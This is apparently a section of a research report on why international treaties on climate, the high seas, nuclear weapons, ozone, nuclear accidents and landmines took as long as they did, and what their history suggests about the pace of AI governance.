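The climate talks became harder as the scientific evidence improved, which suggests that uncertainty about the science was not the main cause of delay. In 1990, the IPCC could not yet attribute the observed warming to human emissions, but states finished the framework convention in less than a year and a half of talks. By 2007, the panel considered it very likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming, yet the Copenhagen conference two years later failed to adopt a new agreement.

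The 1992 convention was easier to agree on because it set no binding limits on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for developed countries only, and governments had to decide who would bear the cost of cutting emissions. In July 1997, before the negotiations ended, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that did not also limit developing countries' emissions. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

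Kyoto's conditions for entry into force added to the delay. The protocol needed 55 parties, including developed countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for 17, so without the United States, the protocol could not enter into force unless Russia joined. Russia did not ratify it until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for Russian membership of the World Trade Organization. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses Kyoto as an example of slow treaty-making and says it took eight years to enter into force, but it took just over seven.

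Paris had a similar condition, 55 parties with 55 percent of world emissions, and met it in less than a year, so the threshold alone did not cause Kyoto's delay. Unlike Kyoto, Paris let each country write its own target, so states no longer had to negotiate everyone's share. Countries must submit targets, but as the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* explains, they have no legal duty to meet them. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators chose this weaker structure partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

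The consensus rule also contributed to the delays. At Copenhagen, a few countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, blocked adoption of a deal that the largest emitters supported. But a year later in Cancún, the chair declared consensus even though Bolivia objected. A single state's power under the rule depends partly on which state it is, and nobody would have overruled the United States or China in the same way.

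Because the United States had joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, a president could also leave without it. The country withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. That same month, the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention. In the 38 years since governments created the IPCC, states have adopted three climate agreements, but none legally limits the largest emitters' emissions.

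### The high seas treaty

The high seas treaty took 21 years, and states only decided to negotiate it after the first 11. A working group set up in 2004 did not meet until 2006, and several governments, including the United States and Russia, doubted that they needed a treaty.

The hardest dispute was over genetic material from deep-sea organisms, which companies might use in drugs or other products. Developing countries wanted a share of the benefits, while several richer countries wanted to keep access free. In 2011, the working group combined this question with protected areas, environmental impact assessments and help for poorer countries in a single package. The package gave each side something to gain, but countries could not get the protected areas until they had settled the dispute over genetic material.

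The conference to negotiate the High Seas Treaty opened in September 2018. The pandemic delayed its fourth session from March 2020 to March 2022, and a fifth session in August 2022 ended without agreement. Delegates finished the text in March 2023. The treaty needed ratification by any 60 states, reached that number in September 2025, and entered into force four months later.

The consensus rule can't explain much of the delay after 2018, because the conference could have adopted the text by a two-thirds vote if efforts to reach consensus failed. The number of parties and the conflict over terms explain the delay better. Fearon's model does too, since the treaty has no end date and no sudden crisis made waiting more harmful. But we can't tell from one case which of these mattered most, and the pandemic alone accounts for about two years.

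The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it, so the treaty's entry into force has not yet created binding duties for American companies that collect deep-sea organisms.

### Would a central institution be slower?

Cihon and colleagues warn that a single international body to govern AI could take a long time to set up, and that the companies and states ahead in AI could establish their own practices in the meantime. They draw on earlier legal research, which found that agreement on a new technology is hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when some states or companies know far more than others. Both conditions apply to AI.

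They also worry about what happens once such a body exists. Its founding rules may be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform itself in the 1990s. Companies would have just one institution to lobby. Governments might lose interest in better proposals if the body failed publicly, and it could block those proposals if it survived without achieving much.

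But Cihon and colleagues also give strong arguments for centralisation. When many bodies share a subject, powerful states can send experts to all of them, while poorer states and campaign groups cannot. The bodies may also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and states did not agree to phase these down until 2016. Separate arrangements sometimes merge, as trade agreements did in the World Trade Organization, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude that how institutions are designed matters more than how centralised they are, and suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and a structure that states can extend one part at a time.

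Their evidence that central bodies are slow to create is also weaker than it looks. It comes mainly from Kyoto and the worldwide trade rounds, in which many states bargained over costly commitments. Those talks might have been just as slow if the states had divided the same commitments among several institutions. A body that only collected information about AI systems would leave the costly commitments for later, so governments would have less reason to hold out for better terms when they created it.

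## Why did nuclear arms control take decades, and did the scientists who spoke first help?

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy in 1944, more than a year before the first test of a bomb. In 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the offer. It was one of the most demanding commitments states have ever discussed. States then reached a series of smaller agreements, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987.

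### Warnings before the first bomb

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and, once in England, learned about the American and British bomb project. Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, recalled hoping that early talks among the wartime allies would create the trust they needed to control the weapon. He put the idea to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. Without an agreement, he warned Roosevelt, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Bohr did not explain how states would check on each other or when the United States would give up its bombs.

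Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. A month later, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected the idea of seeking an agreement on the bomb by telling the world about it. They also ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking secrets to the Russians. They kept this decision so secret that after Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of it. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of the page with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

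Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, made a similar case within weeks of Bohr. On 30 September 1944, they advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and setting up an international body to carry out inspections. It is therefore hard to credit Bohr alone with what American officials did later.

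The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard had more success promoting atomic weapons research than arms control. In 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and their letter prompted the research that became the Manhattan Project, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. In 1945, Szilard brought a memorandum on the danger of an arms race to James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. Two years later, he appealed to the Soviet leader in a magazine piece, *To Stalin*, because he could not get permission to send a private letter. Arms control talks were already deadlocked by then and remained so.

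A committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent a warning to the secretary of war in June 1945. The Franck Report (1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of other countries, because a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder for the United States to win trust for an agreement to control the technology. They suggested that states could do this by rationing uranium ore or keeping account of every pound mined.

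Two months later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a demonstration. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the attacks, as the Franck committee had forecast. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had usually told officials that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years, and President Harry Truman believed him. Groves based his estimate partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, and outsiders knew too little about that effort to challenge the estimate.

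The scientists made mistakes too. The Franck committee thought that states might dilute nuclear fuel so that it would work in power plants but not in bombs. Government advisers relied on the same method the following year, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that it is not technically possible. Even the people with the best early knowledge of the technology did not know enough to design reliable controls, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

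### The American offer

Hiroshima made international control a respectable policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, the experience of a terrible war, the creation of the United Nations and the new prestige of atomic scientists, who organised groups to campaign for control. In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly set it up in January 1946, 20 months after Bohr met Churchill.

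Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what the United States should propose. The committee submitted the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) ten weeks after it was appointed. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every facility that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these facilities among several countries so that no single state could seize them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages.

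Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States promised to eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months after the treaty took effect, that each country punish violations under its own laws, and that the veto stay.

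The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper report from that day, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, predicted that Gromyko would oppose the plan in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place the December vote in the Council. According to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the American energy department, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948.

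### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

One obstacle to agreement was the order in which each side would give something up. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States continued to make bombs. If the Americans then changed their minds, they would have learned a great deal about the Soviet programme and given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan instead required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

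Inspection was just as difficult. Any system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, since some American generals and commentators favoured such an attack in the late 1940s. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country at all.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government much wanted an agreement. American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and many expected to stay ahead for years. Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies, made them less willing to take risks. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic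 Energy* concludes from Soviet records that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

There may have been no deal that both countries' leaders preferred to having their own bombs, so Fearon's model of holding out for better terms does not fit this case well.

The Americans also made avoidable mistakes. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. He spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, even though, as Wallace pointed out, states could respond to a violation without the Security Council's approval. The scientists put more work into a law on who would control atomic energy within the United States than into analysing the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have changed the outcome. By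 1947, even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

### Could an earlier or different offer have worked?

The best argument for an earlier offer is that the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies when Bohr made his proposal, and Stalin had not yet given the bomb the priority it received after Hiroshima. If Roosevelt had approached Stalin in 1944, talks could have begun with less mistrust. However, Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so Roosevelt would have told Stalin little that was new. An early approach might have improved relations between the allies, but it would not have solved the problems of inspection and of who disarmed first, and there is little evidence that Stalin would have accepted controls.

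American officials considered several other offers that would have given the Soviet Union less to object to. In September 1945, Stimson suggested a direct bargain in which the Soviet Union would refrain from building a bomb while the United States and Britain shared peaceful technology and promised not to use their bombs. A State Department plan that December would have let states begin one stage of control before finishing the previous one. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan had no automatic punishments, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the plan's drafters deliberately avoided the subject of the veto. But under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, too, the United States would have kept its bombs until the end of the process.

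Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different politics could have produced an agreement. For example, Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the two powers might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. Equal military strength could also have helped, because each side would then have had similar things to give up. These are guesses about a single case, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

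A smaller request might have had a better chance. In 1952, Vannevar Bush urged the American government to seek an agreement against testing hydrogen bombs before it tested its first that November. Other countries could detect such large explosions from a distance, so a ban would have needed few inspectors, if any. The government rejected the idea, and nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. The total number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

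### Smaller agreements

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It was far weaker than the authority the Acheson–Lilienthal committee had imagined. It does not own the world's uranium, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency can inspect facilities and report violations but can't punish them itself. Helping other countries with civilian technology also suited the United States. The historian Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to stop the spread of weapons, but also to draw attention away from military uses and shape the new world order.

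Formal talks on a nuclear test ban began in October 1958. They stalled over small underground explosions, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty and finished the text in ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Fearon counts only from 1963, which would make the negotiation one of the fastest on record but leaves out almost five years of talks.

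At the United Nations in 1958, Ireland first proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in 1965, once they had a strong common interest in keeping the bomb away from other countries, and agreed on a joint text by 1968. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970, but France and China, which both had the bomb by then, did not join until 1992.

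The superpowers started formal talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, when new American missiles arrived in Europe, and came back in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power that spring, eventually accepted both the American proposal to scrap the missiles and the inspections that his predecessors had refused. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty settled the old argument over inspectors only for these weapons, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

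The ban on all nuclear tests also depended on the end of the Cold War. States negotiated the text from 1994 to 1996 in a conference that worked by consensus. India blocked it there, so supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The treaty still cannot enter into force unless India joins. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

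Limits on long-range weapons came through a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. START I entered into force in 1994, START II never did, and New START followed in 2011. The New START negotiators finished in less than a year, partly because they could build on the inspection system from START I. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, ending the last binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

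| Agreement | First call for it | Formal talks began | In force | From first call | From formal talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control (Baruch Plan) | Bohr, May 1944 | June 1946 | Never agreed | – | – |
| IAEA | Eisenhower, December 1953 | 1954 | July 1957 | 3.6 years | About 3 years |
| Partial Test Ban | India, April 1954 | October 1958 | October 1963 | 9.5 years | 4.9 years |
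| NPT | Ireland, October 1958 | August 1965 | March 1970 | 11.4 years | 4.5 years |
| INF Treaty | NATO, December 1979 | November 1981 | June 1988 | 8.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Ban on all tests | India, April 1954 | January 1994 | Not yet | Over 72 years | Almost 33 years |
| New START | American and Russian presidents, April 2009 | May 2009 | February 2011 | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |

The table times each agreement from the first prominent call for that particular measure. Counting from Bohr's meeting with Churchill instead gives 13 years for the IAEA, 26 for the NPT and 44 for the INF Treaty. For the completed agreements, formal talks and ratification together took two to seven years, similar to treaties in other fields. For most of the remaining time, one government or the other was unwilling to accept terms that it later accepted.

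The NPT is still in force and has 191 parties, but they no longer agree on how well it is working. They review the treaty every five years and try to adopt a document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth and final draft dropped all references to a successor to New START and to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Delegates still disagreed over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegate blamed Iran, while Iran's delegate condemned the American and Israeli attack on the country in February and accused the nuclear powers of breaking their promise to disarm.

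Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) observes that each of the three failed conferences broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that delegates should stop focusing on such disputes. The United States blocked the text in 2015 and Russia did so in 2022 (Pascolini, *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*, 2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. The 2026 failure does not change any country's legal duties, and the next review is due in 2031. But the conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

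### Did the scientists' later campaigns change decisions?

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Within weeks, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years, researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and children's teeth. Testing was now exposing people at home to a danger that had seemed to belong to a future war.

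The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine other well-known intellectuals, most of them scientists, published a manifesto in July 1955. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. No government is known to have changed its policy because of it. But the manifesto led 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since.

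At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic instruments to record underground explosions, which would reduce the need for inspectors. In December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. This is fairly good evidence that the scientists influenced the Soviet negotiating position, but much weaker evidence that they influenced the result, because the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests and so did not require the instruments.

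The American chemist Linus Pauling tried to pressure governments from outside. In January 1958, he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an agreement to stop nuclear testing. At the end of March, the Soviet Union announced that it would suspend testing. In August, Eisenhower offered to do the same, and the nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn.

Pauling's petition was probably less successful than its timing suggests. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, so it lost little by stopping. Eisenhower's own scientific advisers had told him that a halt could preserve America's technical lead, and an international meeting of experts had reported that monitoring was feasible. But public opinion mattered too. Eisenhower told Edward Teller, a physicist who wanted to keep testing, that world opinion was forcing the American government to stop.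 That opinion came from years of alarm about fallout, and no one can say how much the petition added to it.

Public pressure wasn't enough to keep the halt going. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war, finally made both leaders eager for an agreement. They also had other motives. Kennedy hoped a treaty would hinder China, which was working on its own bomb, and both superpowers could keep developing weapons by testing underground.

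The crisis therefore explains the date of the 1963 treaty better than the campaigns do. The campaigns may help explain what the treaty covered, since banning tests above ground ended most of the fallout people had been protesting about but barely affected the arms race. However, difficulties with verification would probably have led to the same compromise.

The case that scientists helped bring about the later agreements is weaker. The superpowers' wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb is enough to explain the NPT. Before the INF Treaty, millions of people in western Europe protested against the new American missiles, but governments deployed them anyway. The protests may have encouraged President Ronald Reagan's 1981 proposal to scrap all such missiles. Some of his officials expected the Soviet Union to reject the offer, but Gorbachev accepted it six years later.

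One scientist, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, did argue for a step that made this possible. Gorbachev had insisted that any deal on the missiles also limit American defences in space. In February 1987, Sakharov publicly urged him to drop that condition, and Gorbachev did so two weeks later. But Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended the same thing in private, so Gorbachev might have dropped it without Sakharov.

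Scientists had the most visible influence when they gave a workable idea to officials who already wanted one, as Oppenheimer's group did in 1946 and the Pugwash scientists did in 1962. Even then, neither group got the agreement it wanted. Bohr's warning came earliest, and its only visible effect on the two leaders who heard it was to make them suspicious of him.

### What the comparison with AI leaves out

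People who want international rules on AI often use the nuclear case as a model. In 2023, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. Röhrlich warns against such simple comparisons. States took more than a decade after Hiroshima to create the first international nuclear agency. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, although the familiar story is that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders they had to. States also chose the controls that governments would accept, even when stricter ones would have been harder to evade.

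Röhrlich is equally sceptical of the common opposing argument that nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because its peaceful and dangerous uses are clearly separate. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins. The current dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment, which contributed to the failure of the 2026 review conference, is an example.

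Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan but list many differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI already has large economic uses, and people in many countries can work on it. Nuclear facilities and tests are easier to monitor than AI development. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more. AI may have no point at which further progress brings little gain, so states could find it harder to stop competing.

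Some of the differences could make AI easier to govern. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less, though the second claim looks less certain now. But the public had seen what the bomb did to two cities before governments began to negotiate, which gave nuclear campaigners an advantage that people worried about AI may never have. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that future technologies may not come with such a clear warning.

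## When have states agreed quickly?

States have sometimes agreed on treaties about dangerous technologies in less than two years. They adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and they negotiated the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in nine months. They signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines fourteen months after a Canadian minister challenged them to agree on one. But a severe shock doesn't guarantee speed. States began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021, when COVID-19 had already killed millions of people, and five years later no country can sign it.

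### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the contamination two days later, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. The following week, the leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a convention that would oblige states to report such accidents. In mid-May, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an early-warning system, so both sides in the Cold War wanted a rule.

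Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and finished a draft on 15 August. The agency's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It needed the consent of only three states and entered into force a month later. The Soviet Union, whose silence after the Chernobyl explosion had prompted the convention, ratified it in December and was bound by it about nine months after the accident.

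The experts could work fast because much of the material already existed. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the IAEA had prepared non-binding guidelines on which accidents to report and what information to share. It published them in January 1985.

The convention also requires very little. A government must promptly tell other countries, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross the border and endanger people there. Each government judges for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and it does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

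Rules on running reactors safely took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. It still relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter aims for both existing and new reactors. A conference in February 2015 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. These talks took place at the same agency and also followed major accidents, so the difference in speed probably had much to do with what governments had to promise.

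### Three clocks for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In a paper published in June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

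| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Protocol in force, January 1989 | 14.5 years |
| Vienna Convention adopted, March 1985 | Protocol in force, January 1989 | 3.8 years |
| Protocol talks open, December 1986 | Protocol adopted, September 1987 | 9 months |

In the years that only the longest clock includes, American consumers began avoiding spray cans with CFCs, a large manufacturer of household products dropped them in 1975, and the federal government then banned most such sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result. The loss left them with too many factories and prices too low for a good profit. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, and its weak profits later made it easier for the company to give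 up CFCs.

Pressure for wider rules then faded. In the early 1980s, the American National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from more than 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

International talks began in 1982, and each side wanted a rule that matched what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFC sprays, while the European Community, which already had a ceiling on production capacity, proposed that others adopt one. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but required no cuts. States also agreed to resume talks on a protocol, aiming to finish in 1987.

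Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. The cause of this "ozone hole" was still unknown when states negotiated the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists then considered it an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have been natural. Outside Antarctica, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless call the hole a political trigger, because it frightened the public in a way that a gradual decline had not. Both accounts can be right, since the hole could make the subject urgent even though negotiators couldn't use it as proof.

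DuPont changed its position on international CFC limits in 1986. That June, under the threat of strict American rules, two of its scientists began studying what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and they found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September, three months before the formal talks began, an alliance of American producers and users accepted international limits, and DuPont announced the same policy shortly afterwards.

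The company also had a commercial motive. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs. As Maxwell and Briscoe explain, an international limit would create the market for the substitutes and stop European producers from taking over the business American companies were losing.

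Sources disagree about how ready the substitutes were. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified the leading alternative by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, and argues that this made political action easier. Benedick puts more weight on the treaty, which set targets beyond the best technology then available and so made research profitable. DuPont had promising chemicals in 1986 but could not yet supply them in quantity. That seems to have been enough, because once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, opponents could no longer say that a phase-out was impossible.

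The European Community was still the main opponent when the talks opened in December. Executives from its companies often sat on official delegations, and Benedick's team found a Community negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The Americans wanted eventual cuts of up to 95 percent, while the Europeans first proposed a freeze. In September 1987, the two sides agreed to halve the use of five CFCs by the end of the century and freeze the use of three related chemicals called halons.

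The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later stopped buying products that contained them. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries another reason to join. The protocol needed ratification by at least eleven parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so it could not take effect without the largest users.

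Developing countries received an extra ten years to comply, but some were still dissatisfied. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." China and India joined only after a 1990 meeting in London, where richer countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the change.

States signed before they had firm evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone. Early results from an Antarctic expedition came about two weeks later, and an international panel confirmed the link in March 1988. Within a week of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

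Governments could respond quickly because the protocol lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new text. If they can't reach consensus, a large majority can decide for everyone. In London, they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Adding new chemicals requires ratification, but the list grew from 8 to more than 90. According to the International Science Council, countries have now phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances on the list.

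The 1987 protocol was an early but inadequate rule, and its members corrected it as they learned more. This approach answered the Collingridge dilemma unusually well, but CFCs were well suited to it because fewer than six companies dominated production and the chemicals were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate policy to be harder because the costs of acting would fall heavily on particular industries.

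### A landmine ban without the major powers

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, formed in 1992. Its members first worked through the United Nations' disarmament talks but found them slow and bureaucratic, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Land Mines*. Those talks made decisions by consensus, and in May 1996 they produced only modest new limits.

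That October, Canada hosted a conference of 50 states that were open to a ban. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, closed it by inviting governments to come back in December 1997 and sign a finished treaty. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. *Adoption of the Convention*, the official history of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, describes a series of meetings over the next year. In Brussels in June, 97 of the 154 states attending signed a declaration that accepted the Austrian draft as the basis for negotiation.

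The last stage of negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty took three weeks. Delegates met in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and adopted the text on 18 September 1997. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, but gave up when the other states refused. It could have blocked the treaty if the rules had required consensus.

Supporters also did not insist on strong verification. At a meeting in Bonn in April, some governments argued that the treaty would be ineffective without detailed checks. Others replied that its purpose was humanitarian and that a clear prohibition mattered more. The final text relies on annual reports and on fact-finding missions that members can vote to send. Negotiators of nuclear treaties could rarely accept such limited checks, because a few hidden warheads would matter far more than a few hidden mines.

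The duties are strict. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. But most of the governments in Oslo did not think they needed the weapon, so their armies gave up little. Clearing land was a heavy burden for countries such as Cambodia and Angola, but they could ask richer members for help.

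In December 1997, 122 countries signed the landmine treaty. It entered into force about 15 months later, on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification and a little over six years after the campaign for it was founded. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests entered into force faster, about two months after it was signed, though it needed only three ratifications. The test ban is an exception to the Canadian parliament's library's claim, quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), that the landmine treaty entered into force faster than any other multilateral arms treaty.

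The official history credits the result largely to the campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The treaty's supporters wrote that history, so it will naturally be generous to both, but the Norwegian Nobel Committee reached a similar judgement when it gave the campaign the 1997 peace prize. The campaigners had an advantage over people who warn about a future technology, because mines had been maiming civilians for decades. Their four years of work before Axworthy's invitation also gave ministers a simple demand that a group of governments already supported.

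Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined, so the ban is unfinished when measured by lead time.

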